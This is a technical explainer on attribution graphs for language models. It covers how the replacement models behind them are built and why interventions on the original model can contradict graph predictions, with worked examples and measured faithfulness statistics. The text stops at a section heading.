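# Why interventions on a real model contradict attribution-graph predictions

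## What an attribution graph predicts and what counts as a contradiction

An attribution graph is a diagram of the internal steps a language model took to reach one output on one prompt. Its nodes represent the words of the prompt, concepts active inside the model and candidate outputs. Each arrow has a number that measures how much one node contributed to another. For the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", a graph of Gemma-2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google, has a route from Dallas to a group of "Texas" nodes and then to nodes that promote the word "Austin". It also has shortcuts from Dallas to Austin that bypass the Texas nodes.

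The Dallas graph comes from a joint review by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues developed the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), using two of Anthropic's models. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues then released an open-source version in *circuit-tracer* (2025). By the time of the joint review, users of the website Neuronpedia had generated more than 7,000 graphs.

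Analysts compute attribution graphs in a simplified copy of the model they want to explain, and the copy may reach the same output by different means. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat a graph as a hypothesis, which the analyst tests by changing some internal activity in the original model and observing the effects. Sometimes the original model does not respond as the graph implies. Whether such a result contradicts the graph depends on how the copy differs from the original and exactly which predictions follow from the graph's arrows.

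### The parts of a transformer

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token position. Each layer adds to that vector twice. In the notation of Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, slightly simplified:

$$x_{\text{mid}} = x_{\text{pre}} + \sum_{\text{heads } h} \text{attn}_h(x_{\text{pre}}), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

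Every component adds its output to a vector that researchers call the residual stream, so this vector is always the sum of all earlier components' outputs.

Attention heads move information between positions. Each head's attention pattern is the set of weights with which one position reads from earlier ones, and its query-key (QK) computation recalculates those weights for every prompt. The information being moved passes through a fixed linear map, the output-value (OV) circuit. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) applies a nonlinear function to each position separately. Before components read the vector, the model divides it by a measure of its size, called the normalization denominator. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into one score, or logit, for each vocabulary token. A token with a higher logit is more likely to come next.

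If we treat the attention patterns and normalization denominators as fixed, the MLPs are the only nonlinear part of this description, so the simplified copy replaces them.

### From features to a replacement model

Individual MLP neurons are poor units of explanation, because a typical neuron responds to many unrelated things. Researchers instead train a second, much wider network to find features. A feature is a direction in the model's activity that is active on few inputs and often has a readable meaning, such as "Texas" or "about to say a sport". A transcoder is a sparse layer of such features, trained to reproduce an MLP's output from the MLP's input. In the version of Dunefsky and colleagues it computes

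$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each feature has two vectors. The encoder vector determines how active the feature is on a given input, and the decoder vector, scaled by that activation, is what the feature adds to the output. The training loss penalises both the distance between the transcoder's output and the true MLP output, and the total feature activity. The second penalty keeps most features at zero most of the time.

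A transcoder that does this for one layer is a per-layer transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues mostly used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose features read at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The reconstruction of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ then draws on features from every layer up to $\ell$:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

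Here $a^{\ell'}$ holds the activations of the features that read at layer $\ell'$. Their activation function, JumpReLU, takes a feature's pre-activation as input and returns it unchanged above a threshold and zero below it. The largest dictionary for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and the largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million, with an average of 235 active.

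The replacement model is the original model with every MLP output replaced by its reconstruction. It is a rather weak substitute for the original. With the largest CLT, the 18-layer replacement model agreed with the original on the most likely next token for half of the test prompts. The test set was harder than ordinary text because it left out tokens that the original predicted with more than 80% confidence. Small reconstruction errors at one layer also make the inputs to the next layer inaccurate.

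For any single prompt, though, an analyst can remove the errors by hand. *Circuit Tracing* defines a local replacement model, built for one prompt, with three properties:

- It uses the CLT in place of the MLPs, as the replacement model does.
- It takes the attention patterns and normalization denominators from the original model's run on that prompt and keeps them frozen.
- At every layer and position it adds a constant correction, equal to the true MLP output minus the CLT's reconstruction.

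A full replacement model leaves its reconstruction errors uncorrected. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* describes a local replacement model as adjusting for these errors to preserve the original MLP outputs.

The result is one large network that spans all the tokens of the prompt. Its neurons are the features active at each position, its connections are linear, and the corrections act like bias terms. Only the features' own thresholds remain nonlinear.

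### The graph and its arithmetic

The attribution graph depicts this network. *Circuit Tracing* distinguishes four types of node: the token embeddings of the prompt, the active features, the output logits (enough to cover 95% of the probability, up to ten), and error nodes. An error node holds the part of an MLP output that the transcoder failed to reproduce. It has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, since the local replacement model treats it as a constant.

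An edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is a fixed linear weight. For two features of per-layer transcoders at the same position, with no attention in between, $w$ is simply the dot product of the source's decoder vector with the target's encoder vector. In general it is a sum over all linear routes from source to target. A route that stays in the residual stream leaves the vector as it is. A route that goes through an attention head multiplies the vector by that head's OV matrix and by the attention weight recorded on the prompt. A cross-layer feature writes at several layers, so its weight adds up the routes from each of them. Routes through other features do not count towards the edge, because those show up in the graph as paths of two or more steps. As Hanna and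 colleagues explain, one backward pass from the target gives the exact direct effect of every earlier node on it, with all nonlinear parts held constant.

Linearity has a convenient consequence. The pre-activation $h_t$ of a feature is the sum of its incoming edges:

$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

So the graph accounts for a feature's activity completely, even if some of the account consists of unexplained error nodes.

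An example with three features and one logit shows how a graph produces a prediction. Feature A has an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5 to feature B, so it adds 3 to B. Other inputs add 1, giving B an activation of 4. B has a weight of 0.5 to feature C, so it adds 2 to C. Other inputs again add 1, giving C an activation of 3. C has a weight of 1 to the logit, so it adds 3 to the logit.

If A is set to zero, B keeps only the 1 it receives from elsewhere. C then receives 0.5 from B plus its own 1, so it contributes 1.5 to the logit. The graph therefore predicts that removing A lowers the logit by 1.5, which matches the product along the path, $2 \times 1.5 \times 0.5 \times 1 = 1.5$.

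The calculation assumed that all the weights stay the same, that the contributions "from elsewhere" stay at 1, and that B and C stay above their thresholds.

Real graphs are too large for this kind of bookkeeping. Even after pruning, which by default removes about nine nodes in ten, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Ameisen and colleagues therefore summarise the paths between two nodes in one score, the indirect influence. They take the absolute value of every edge and divide each by the sum over the target's incoming edges, so that the inputs to every node sum to 1. With these numbers in a matrix $\mathbf{A}$ (rows for targets, columns for sources), the influence matrix is

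$$\mathbf{B} = \mathbf{A} + \mathbf{A}^2 + \mathbf{A}^3 + \cdots = (I - \mathbf{A})^{-1} - I$$

The bold letters are matrices, unrelated to features A and B. The first power of $\mathbf{A}$ covers direct edges, the second covers paths of two edges, and so on, so each entry of $\mathbf{B}$ is the sum of the strengths of all paths from one node to another.

In the example, A supplies three quarters of B's input, B supplies two thirds of C's, and C supplies all of the logit's. The influence of A on the logit is therefore $\tfrac{3}{4} \times \tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 = 0.5$. This equals the share of the logit contribution that ablating A removes, but only because every edge is positive and no feature switches off. If A instead contributed −3 to B and other nodes contributed 7, B would still be 4, but A's influence on the logit would be $0.3 \times \tfrac{2}{3} = 0.2$, and removing A would raise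 the logit contribution from 3 to 4.5. Indirect influence ranks nodes by how much they matter, but the direction and size of an effect have to be worked out from the signed edges.

### Why the copy matches until someone disturbs it

On the prompt for which an analyst builds it, the local replacement model reproduces every activation and every logit of the original exactly. This sounds impressive but follows from the construction. Write $x_0$ for the input that an MLP receives on the unperturbed prompt. The local replacement model, simplified here to a single layer, outputs

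$$\text{TC}(x) + \big[\text{MLP}(x_0) - \text{TC}(x_0)\big]$$

At $x = x_0$ the two transcoder terms cancel, leaving the true MLP output. The match would be just as exact with a very bad transcoder, but the corrections would be larger.

When an intervention shifts the input to $x_0 + \delta$, the bracketed correction stays fixed, but the original MLP computes a new output. The two models then agree only if the outputs of the transcoder and the MLP *change* by the same amount. Suppose the MLP's output along some direction is 10 and the transcoder's is 8, so the correction is 2. If an upstream ablation lowers the transcoder's output to 5, the local replacement model gives 5 + 2 = 7. The original MLP may depend on its input differently, so its output might drop only to 9.

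Ameisen and colleagues compare this to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function near one point and drifts away from it further out. The comparison is, if anything, generous, because a first-order Taylor approximation matches both the function's value and its slope, whereas the correction term guarantees only the value. Training on many inputs gives some reason to expect similar slopes but doesn't guarantee them. The attention patterns and normalization denominators raise the same issue, because the copy holds them at their old values, while the original model would recompute them unless they were frozen there too.

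Mechanistic faithfulness is how similarly the two models respond to the same perturbation. Their unperturbed outputs match by construction, so testing whether the copy works the way the original does requires a perturbation.

### Three objects that can disagree

An intervention has three effects to compare: the effect calculated by reading the graph's edges linearly, as in the arithmetic that took the logit contribution from 3 to 1.5; the effect of perturbing the local replacement model and running it forward; and the effect of the corresponding perturbation on the original model.

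The linear reading and the perturbed local replacement model can give different results because features have thresholds. Suppose B and C each have a threshold of 0.5. Setting A to zero leaves B at 1 and C at 1.5, both above threshold, and the two calculations agree. If the analyst instead sets A to −2, the opposite of its normal value, the linear reading gives B a value of $1 - 3 = -2$, C a value of $-1 + 1 = 0$, and a logit contribution of 0. But a feature cannot have negative activation, so in the local replacement model B is 0, C still receives 1 from elsewhere, and the logit contribution is 1. Features that were inactive on the prompt can also switch on, and an ordinary graph has no nodes for them.

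*DifFRACT* (2026), which applies circuit tracing to an image-generating model, runs its ablations in the original model because a perturbation experiment in the local replacement model is "by definition consistent with the graph". This is the right choice, since only experiments in the original model can test whether the graph describes that model. But where features have thresholds, an experiment in the replacement model is guaranteed to be consistent with the graph only as long as no feature crosses its threshold.

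The other gap is between the perturbed local replacement model and the original model, and it measures mechanistic faithfulness in the strict sense. Suppose the original model, with A at −2, still shows a logit contribution of 2.2. The linear reading predicted 0, so it is off by 2.2. Treating a network with thresholds as linear accounts for 1 of this, and a real difference between the replacement model and the original accounts for the other 1.2. An analyst who never runs the perturbation in the replacement model cannot separate the two errors. The gaps can also have opposite signs and cancel, in which case the prediction succeeds even though the two models responded differently.

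### How an intervention works, and why direct edges pass almost automatically

An intervention is a deliberate change to a feature's activity in the original model. The analyst multiplies the feature's normal activation by a steering factor. A factor of 0 ablates the feature, −1 reverses its sign, and 2 doubles it. The original model has no single neuron for feature A, so the analyst makes the change using A's decoder vector. *DifFRACT* ablates a feature by subtracting its activation times its decoder vector from the MLP output at one position, leaving all other positions unchanged. The activation of a downstream feature B in the original model means the output of B's encoder when applied to that model's residual stream.

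Cross-layer features complicate this because they write to many layers. Adding the altered decoder vector at each of those layers as the model runs risks counting the effect twice. In the original model, what happens at layer 3 may already depend on what happened at layer 2, so a change at layer 2 would carry over to layer 3 by itself, and the analyst would then add it a second time.

Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching. They choose a range of layers, compute the altered MLP outputs for that range once at the start, and fix the MLPs to those values. The model runs freely after the range ends. No MLP inside the range can respond to the change, so knock-on effects, which reach their target through at least one intermediate feature, begin only after the range.

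Another method, iterative patching, recomputes the features inside the range step by step, and is the default in Hanna and colleagues' library. It captures knock-on effects within the range, but it computes them through the transcoder's features, so the result mixes the replacement model's response with the original's. Constrained patching is therefore the cleaner test of whether the original model contradicts the graph.

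Not every success under constrained patching is evidence for the graph. Suppose A writes from layer 2 onwards, B reads at layer 6 and C reads at layer 10, and the analyst ablates A with the MLPs of layers 2 to 5 fixed and all attention patterns frozen. Only linear operations with known weights then connect A to B, so B has to fall by the amount on the edge, which was calculated with the same multiplication. Any vector added to the residual stream at that point would shift B by the matching dot product, even if it played no part in the model's own computation. Ameisen and colleagues say that direct interactions are "nearly forced" to be confirmed in such experiments, and guaranteed when the fixed range extends to the layer where the target reads. If the range ends earlier, as it does here for C, MLPs between source and target can still react and change the result.

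The step from B to C is different because no unit in the original model has to act on B's fall from 4 to 1, which the analyst measures with the transcoder's encoder. C will fall to 1.5 only if the original MLPs from layer 6 onwards change their outputs roughly as B's decoder vectors describe, and they will do so only if the transcoder has captured how those MLPs respond to their input. The experiment tests whether it has, so a report that ablating A lowered B is worth little without the results for C and the logit.

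The test also works only if a change in B can affect C. If the analyst fixes the MLPs all the way to layer 10, B's fall cannot reach C through them, and C stays at 3 whatever the original model would have done.

### Kinds of contradiction

In the example, the graph predicts that ablating A lowers the logit by 1.5 if attention is frozen and the range is chosen well. The original model can differ from this prediction in four ways.

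| Kind | What the original model does in the example |
|---|---|
| No effect | B falls to 1, but C and the logit stay where they were |
| Wrong size | The logit falls by 0.4, or by 4 |
| Wrong sign | The logit rises |
| Effect without a path | Ablating a feature D, which has no path to C, changes C |

The number of contradictions an analyst finds depends on how strictly they compare predictions with results. In their case studies, Ameisen and colleagues typically perturbed supernodes, which are groups of features that an analyst treats as one because they play a similar role on the prompt. For example, three features that respond to "digital" in different contexts do the same job when the model only needs the letter D. They then checked whether other supernodes and the output moved in the expected direction. By this standard, a fall of 0.4 is a success even if the graph predicted a fall of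 1.5. Ameisen and colleagues say that this validation is very coarse and that the graphs in principle make much finer predictions, down to the effect of any one feature on any other.

Large statistical comparisons have a different limitation, as they can miss effects in the wrong direction. Indirect influence has no sign, so both Ameisen and colleagues and *DifFRACT* compare it with the absolute size of the ablation effect. If the signed edges imply that a feature lowers its target but the feature actually raises it, the result still counts as agreement, as long as the size is about right. Finding the error requires an experiment that records the direction of the effect.

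Effects without a path in the graph need the most care because pruning deletes weak nodes and edges. A path missing from a pruned graph means only that the influence was small enough to drop, so the full graph should be checked. Even there, the prediction of no effect is usually approximate. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the graph of the 18-layer model has two parallel routes to "basketball", one from "Michael Jordan" features and one from "sport" features. When Ameisen and colleagues ablated either group, the logit changed a great deal and the other group changed comparatively little. They took this to confirm that the routes are parallel, which seems fair, although a strict reader could call the small change a contradiction.

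Some failed predictions do not contradict the graph. A graph covers one prompt, so a feature that behaves differently on another prompt contradicts only the analyst's generalisation. A prediction based on a feature's label can also fail without contradicting the graph. On the prompt "calc: 36+59=", Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a final digit of 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to itself in the ones column. By that logic, suppressing the features for a final digit of 9 should give 92, from 6 plus 6, but the model answered 91. No edge in the graph implied 92. The graph did imply that suppressing either digit would weaken the features that carry the last digit of the sum and leave the ones that carry its rough size mostly intact, and the experiments largely confirmed this.

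## How often predictions and interventions disagree

How often attribution graphs fail depends on the prediction being tested. They rank features by importance fairly well, predict the full effect of a perturbation moderately well one layer later, and predict it badly many layers later. Most of the evidence comes from three tests in which Ameisen and colleagues perturbed the original model systematically, instead of checking a few hypotheses about one prompt.

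### Which features matter to the output

The first test asked whether a graph picks out the features that matter to the model's answer. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature, using constrained patching over various layer ranges. For each ablation they measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the next-token probabilities $p$ of the undisturbed model and the probabilities $q$ after the ablation:

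$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The divergence is zero if the ablation leaves every probability unchanged, and it grows as the two distributions move apart.

They then compared three possible predictors of this effect. The feature's indirect influence on the logit predicted it best, followed by the weight of its direct edge to the logit and then by its activation. Indirect influence differs from the direct edge mainly by counting paths through other features, so its advantage is some evidence that those paths correspond to something in the original model.

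The agreement score was a Pearson correlation between the logarithms of the two quantities. Logarithms suit KL divergence because it doesn't grow in proportion to changes in the logits. If an ablation shifts the logit of each token $i$ by a small amount $\delta_i$, then

$$D_{\text{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Var}_p(\delta)$$

where the variance weights each token by its probability. Doubling all the shifts therefore quadruples the divergence. On a log-log plot this only makes the line steeper, and the correlation stays the same.

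However, the correlation doesn't measure the absolute size of effects. The score would be the same if every ablation had a tenth of the effect that the graph implies. Features with tiny effects also count as much as important ones, because the step from 0.001 to 0.01 is as long on a log scale as the step from 0.1 to 1. KL divergence doesn't measure the direction of a change, so an ablation that makes "Austin" more likely can have the same score as one that makes it less likely.

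### How strongly features affect each other

The second test looked at pairs of features inside the model. Ameisen and colleagues again used 20 prompts and ablated every feature in each graph, this time recording the activations of the features downstream. If the ablated feature reads at layer $i$, the patching range ran from layer $i$ to layer $i+2$, a choice they call arbitrary. They measured the effect of source $s$ on target $t$ as

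$$e_{s \to t} = \frac{|a_t^{\text{ablated}} - a_t|}{a_t}$$

and compared it with the indirect influence of $s$ on $t$. Averaged over the prompts, the Spearman correlation was 0.72.

A Spearman correlation compares only the order of two lists. It is 1 if the pairs with more influence always have larger effects, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. If influence and effect were jointly normal after a suitable rescaling, a correlation of 0.72 would mean that, of two feature pairs drawn at random, the one with more influence would have the larger effect about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

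Ameisen and colleagues also plotted the results for three of their example prompts. Relatively few pairs had a large influence and no ablation effect, or a small influence and a large effect, so the most blatant contradictions seem to be uncommon at this range.

The 0.72 correlation is hard to interpret as a measure of mechanistic faithfulness because some parts of the experimental design raise it and others lower it. Direct effects on features that read within the patching range, or soon after it, almost have to match the predictions, so they raise the correlation without testing how the original MLPs respond.

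But the influence score would not correlate perfectly with the effects of interventions even if the original model responded exactly like the local replacement model. In the earlier example, where B is 4, removing A changes B by 75% whether A contributes 3 or −3, but A's influence on B is 0.75 in the first case and 0.3 in the second.

Paths of opposite sign cause more apparent contradictions. Suppose a source adds 2 to a target through one intermediate feature and subtracts 2 through another. The signed edges correctly predict that ablating the source leaves the target unchanged, but indirect influence adds the absolute strengths of both paths. The pair then appears in the data as a strong influence with no effect. Ameisen and colleagues report that features often act on each other through several paths, sometimes with different signs, so such cases are unlikely to be rare.

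Running the same ablations in the local replacement model and correlating their effects with influence would show how much of the shortfall from 1 comes from the influence score itself. Without this control, the correlation of 0.72 is good evidence that influence is a useful guide to where to intervene, but rather indirect evidence of how faithful the replacement model is.

### The same perturbation in both models

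The third test does not use the influence score. Ameisen and colleagues applied the same perturbation to the 18-layer research model and to its local replacement model, then ran both forward. At each later layer, they subtracted the unperturbed activations from the perturbed ones to get two vectors, the change $u$ in the research model and the change $v$ in the replacement model. Features that had been inactive on the prompt could switch on in the replacement model, so this tests the whole replacement model and not only the nodes in one graph.

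Each perturbation affected a single token position. Some changed an upstream feature, which Ameisen and colleagues consider closest to what happens in normal use. Others added a feature's encoder vector to the residual stream. The replacement model is most sensitive to these directions, so they are a demanding test. The rest added a random direction, which may lie mostly in relatively inactive dimensions.

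They compared the two changes by cosine similarity and by normalized mean squared error. If we normalize by the squared length of the original model's change, these are

$$c = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}, \qquad E = \frac{\|v - u\|^2}{\|u\|^2}$$

Cosine similarity measures direction alone. The error depends on direction and magnitude together.

The headline figures, measured one layer after the perturbation, were a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized error of about 0.4. For the largest dictionary, the cosine similarity one layer later ranged from about 0.6 to 0.8 across different layers and kinds of perturbation.

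The two headline figures can be combined. Write $r = \|v\|/\|u\|$ for the size of the replacement's change relative to the original's. Expanding the square gives

$$E = 1 + r^2 - 2rc$$

Predicting no change ($r = 0$) gives an error of 1, so an error of 0.4 is a clear improvement. With a cosine of 0.8, the lowest error any $r$ can achieve is $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$, which is close to the measured 0.4. The figures are averages, so the calculation is approximate, but it suggests that one layer later almost all of the error is in the direction of the change. The replacement's change points about 37 degrees away from the original's and is between 60% and 100% as long.

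Predictions and interventions disagree more further downstream, because a wrong change at one layer becomes a wrong input to the next, where the transcoder adds its own error. Ameisen and colleagues found that these compounding errors gradually make the predicted direction of change less accurate and can be "catastrophically detrimental" to the predicted magnitude. They suspect the cause is how the replacement model handles normalization.

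The formula shows how much damage a wrong magnitude can do. If the cosine had fallen to 0.6 and the predicted change were three times too large, the error would be $1 + 9 - 3.6 = 6.4$. The replacement model would then do more than six times worse than a prediction of no change, even though its change still pointed roughly the right way. (These values are illustrative.)

Larger dictionaries reconstructed the 18-layer model's MLP outputs better, with normalized error falling to about 11.5% at 10 million features, but they did not predict the effects of perturbations better. The directions of those effects were largely consistent across dictionary sizes, with signs that the largest dictionaries did slightly worse, and errors in magnitude compounded more with larger dictionaries. A low reconstruction error therefore doesn't imply that the replacement model will respond correctly to an intervention.

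Cross-layer and per-layer transcoders had broadly similar cosine similarities. The per-layer version had a lower normalized error one layer after the intervention, but in the largest per-layer models the errors then grew slightly faster. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that cross-layer features may have an advantage over longer distances because they can write directly to later layers, which shortens the paths through the replacement model. On a capital-city analogy, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps in the cross-layer graph and 3.7 in the per-layer graph.

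Because the normalized error in that comparison depends on the size of the perturbation, Ameisen and colleagues rescaled each perturbation of the layer 5 features so that layer 6 always moved by the same proportion of its magnitude.

The test also held attention patterns fixed in both models. If a perturbation would have made a head attend to a different word, neither $u$ nor $v$ includes the effects of that change. A cosine of 0.8 therefore measures agreement only for the parts of the network that were free to respond, and an intervention that lets attention change can contradict the graph for a reason this test could not detect. Freezing attention is standard when building such graphs, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) does it for models that take images as well as text. But freezing it in the original model too tests the replacement model under the conditions most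 favourable to it.

### How a decent rank correlation and large errors can coexist

A Spearman correlation of 0.72 is compatible with an error that compounds over layers because the correlation depends only on the rank order of the effects, not their size. The invented numbers below compare how far the replacement model predicts five features will fall after an ablation with how far they fall in the original model.

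| Feature | Predicted fall | Measured fall | Predicted rank | Measured rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| F2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| F3 | 2 | 0.5 | 3 | 4 |
| F4 | 1 | 0.3 | 4 | 5 |
| F5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 5 | 3 |

The Spearman correlation is 0.7. The cosine similarity between the two columns of falls is 0.98, because the large values dominate it and are in roughly the right proportion. But the normalized error is 2.3, more than twice that of predicting no change. The prediction would satisfy an analyst who wanted to know which feature would fall most, but would badly mislead one who wanted to know whether F1 would fall enough to change the model's answer.

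Ranking is even easier in real graphs, because influences can differ by orders of magnitude. If one source has an influence of 0.3 on its target and another has 0.001, a fivefold error in either effect will not reverse their order.

The tests also measured different things. The influence test covered only features already active on the prompt and measured how much each one changed. The comparison of the two models covered the whole activation vector, including parts that matter little to the behaviour under study. It also tracked error from layer to layer, whereas a single correlation over all feature pairs mixes near targets with distant ones. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that predictive power is reasonably good a few layers downstream of a perturbation and much worse many layers downstream.

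### Why the case studies succeed anyway

Interventions in published case studies usually work, even though errors compound badly in the systematic tests. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements "seem at odds" with those successes, and they suspect a combination of factors. Their description of the case studies shows several ways in which those experiments were easier to pass than the systematic tests.

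The hypotheses covered short paths, typically one feature activating a second, which makes some token more likely, and each experiment tested only that part of the graph. The interventions usually changed a whole supernode, so errors in the effects of individual features could average out. An intervention counted as a success if it produced a change in the predicted direction. In the invented table, every feature falls as predicted, so this test would count five successes out of five despite the normalized error of 2.3.

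In the case studies, the analysts also typically tried several layer ranges and reported the one with the largest effect, and they sometimes used oversized steering factors. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", they chose the final patching layer for each supernode that most reduced the "DAG" logit. Picking the largest of several results makes a finding of no effect less likely and makes the reported effect size a poor test of the size the graph implies.

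Searching over patching ranges is reasonable, though, because constrained patching requires choosing a range, and a bad choice can hide a real mechanism. The "Analytics" features in this example act mainly through features such as "say _A" and "say DAG", which sit in layer 13 and beyond. If the patching range extends over those layers, the intermediate features can no longer pass the change on. If the graph is right, the effect should therefore level off before layer 13 and shrink as the range extends towards the last layer. This is more specific than "the logit will fall", and an analyst could use it to fix the range before running the experiment, which would make a failure much harder to explain away.

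Ameisen and colleagues chose case studies in which attention was not central to the computation, after finding many others where it was and the graphs were of little use. Their success rate therefore describes selected hypotheses about favourable prompts and does not estimate how often a randomly chosen prediction from a randomly chosen graph would hold.

### Tests on other models

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) reports a more recent measurement on an open-weight language model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. Unlike the influence tests, this measurement accounts for the signs of effects. The graphs were built using sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which, unlike transcoders, learn features by reconstructing a model's activations from those same activations. Each node represents a feature's activity over a whole turn of a conversation,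 and each edge is a first-order, gradient-based estimate of how much one feature affects another in a later layer.

Der and colleagues took 300 conversations of two, four or six turns and built graphs with three kinds of SAE. One kind was trained on individual tokens, another on the average activation over a turn, and a nested design combined the two. They tested the 40 strongest edges between layers in each graph, for a total of 36,000 interventions. For each edge, they added a unit vector in the source feature's decoder direction at every token of the source turn and measured the change in the target's pre-activation.

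The predicted sign was right about 100% of the time on average for each kind of SAE and at least 95% of the time in every graph, which means at most two wrong signs among 40 edges. Unsigned influence can't predict signs. The test is fairly lenient, though, because it leaves out effects that are missing from the graph, covering only the strongest edges, and because a gradient should get the sign right for any sufficiently small change. Removing a feature can be a much larger change than adding a vector of length 1.

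Predicted and measured effect sizes agreed less well. Der and colleagues report substantial correlations between edge weights and measured changes, but these were weaker for turn-averaged features and declined as conversations got longer. They attribute the decline to higher-order effects, which a first-order estimate omits and which accumulate over longer texts.

The design leaves room for a more mundane explanation. For a turn-averaged feature with activation $\alpha$ in a turn of $|T|$ tokens, the edge weight is

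$$w = \frac{\alpha}{|T|} \sum_t \hat{d} \cdot g_t$$

where $\hat{d}$ is the decoder direction and $g_t$ is the gradient at token $t$. The intervention adds $\hat{d}$ at every token without scaling it by $\alpha$, so to first order the measured change should be

$$o \approx \sum_t \hat{d} \cdot g_t = \frac{|T|}{\alpha}\, w$$

Two edges of equal weight have different expected effects if their source turns differ in length or their source features differ in activation. The sign is unaffected, because $|T|/\alpha$ is always positive, but the differences in size would lower the correlation even if the first-order estimate were exact. Longer conversations have more turns over which lengths and activations can vary, so it is hard to know how much of the decline reflects the model's nonlinear behaviour.

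*DifFRACT* adds evidence about the final images produced by FLUX.1[schnell], an image generator. In ten experiments, human annotators compared pairs of images generated from the same random seed, one with an intervention and one without, and answered a fixed question about each pair without knowing which image was which. Five experiments had three annotators, who agreed well (pairwise kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.71 to 0.80), and the other five had only one.

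One experiment tested ways to correct the model's tendency to give certain objects a particular colour. With the same intervention budget, changing features chosen from the graph corrected the colour more often than changing the target feature alone. It also destroyed the object less often than changing features chosen because they were active at the same time. The second comparison is more informative because it shows that the graph's edges helped to select better interventions than activity alone.

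The selection of cases was also somewhat stricter than in many exploratory studies. The researchers searched about 150 graphs and kept each one that suggested a testable hypothesis, whether or not the intervention later worked. But the graphs cover only the first 16 of the model's 57 blocks, while the annotators judged the finished image. When an intervention fails to change the image as expected, the cause may lie in the 41 later blocks, which the graphs don't cover.

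## Attention patterns that shift under the intervention

An attribution graph uses frozen attention patterns, so its edges show what each head carried from one word to another, but not why the head read from that word. If an intervention changes where a head reads, no edge describes the effect of that change.

### Three parts of the change in a head's output

An attention head writing to a given position reads from each position $k$ with weight $\pi_k$. If the head read only from position $k$, it would add $v_k$ to a target feature's pre-activation, where $v_k$ is the dot product of the target's encoder vector with the output of the head's OV circuit applied to the residual stream at $k$. The head therefore adds $\sum_k \pi_k v_k$ to the target's pre-activation.

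An intervention further upstream can change the weights by $\Delta\pi_k$ and the content by $\Delta v_k$. If we hold the normalization denominators fixed, the head's contribution changes by

$$\underbrace{\sum_k \pi_k\,\Delta v_k}_{\text{content term}} + \underbrace{\sum_k \Delta\pi_k\, v_k}_{\text{pattern term}} + \underbrace{\sum_k \Delta\pi_k\,\Delta v_k}_{\text{joint term}}$$

The content term is the effect of changing the content the head reads while keeping its old attention weights. The pattern term is the effect of changing the weights while keeping the old content, and the joint term is the product of the two changes. The graph keeps only the content term because freezing attention sets every $\Delta\pi_k$ to zero.

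A head's attention weights are the softmax of its attention scores, $\pi_k = e^{s_k} / \sum_j e^{s_j}$, so they are positive and sum to 1. Suppose a head can read from two tokens with scores of 2 and 0. The weights are then 0.88 and 0.12. If the tokens' values for the target are 3 and −1, the target receives $0.88 \times 3 - 0.12 \times 1 = 2.52$. If an intervention lowers the first score to 0 without changing the values, both weights become 0.5 and the target receives 1.0. The head's contribution falls by 60%, but the graph predicts no change.

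Most interventions change content as well. If the first token's value also falls from 3 to 2, there are four combinations of pattern and content:

| | Old pattern (0.88, 0.12) | New pattern (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Old content (3, −1) | 2.52 | 1.0 |
| New content (2, −1) | 1.64 | 0.5 |

The graph predicts a fall of 0.88, from 2.52 to 1.64, but the fall in the model is 2.02 when attention is free to change. The pattern term contributes −1.52 and the joint term +0.38. The joint term is positive here because the head attends less to the token whose value fell.

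Changes in attention can also reverse the sign of an effect. Suppose a target attends to two positions with values 3 and −1. Both attention scores start at 0, so the target receives 1.0. An intervention then lowers the first value to 2 but raises its score to 2. The graph, which holds attention fixed, predicts that the target's input will fall to 0.5. When attention is free to change, the input rises to 1.64.

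A large shift in attention does not always have much effect on the target, though. The weights sum to 1, so any weight that one token loses goes to the others. With two tokens, the pattern term is $\Delta\pi_1 (v_1 - v_2)$, which is zero if both tokens contribute the same amount to the target. A change in scores also has little effect when one token's score is much higher than the others. With scores of 10 and 0, lowering the first by 2 reduces its weight by about 0.0003.

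The effect of an intervention also depends on which position it changes. A feature at the position a head reads from (the key side) can affect both the content and the score. When a head reads from an earlier word, a feature at the position doing the reading (the query side) affects only the scores. Its whole effect through that head is therefore in the pattern term, and the graph may have no path for it.

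### Three prompts on which the graph leaves out the important step

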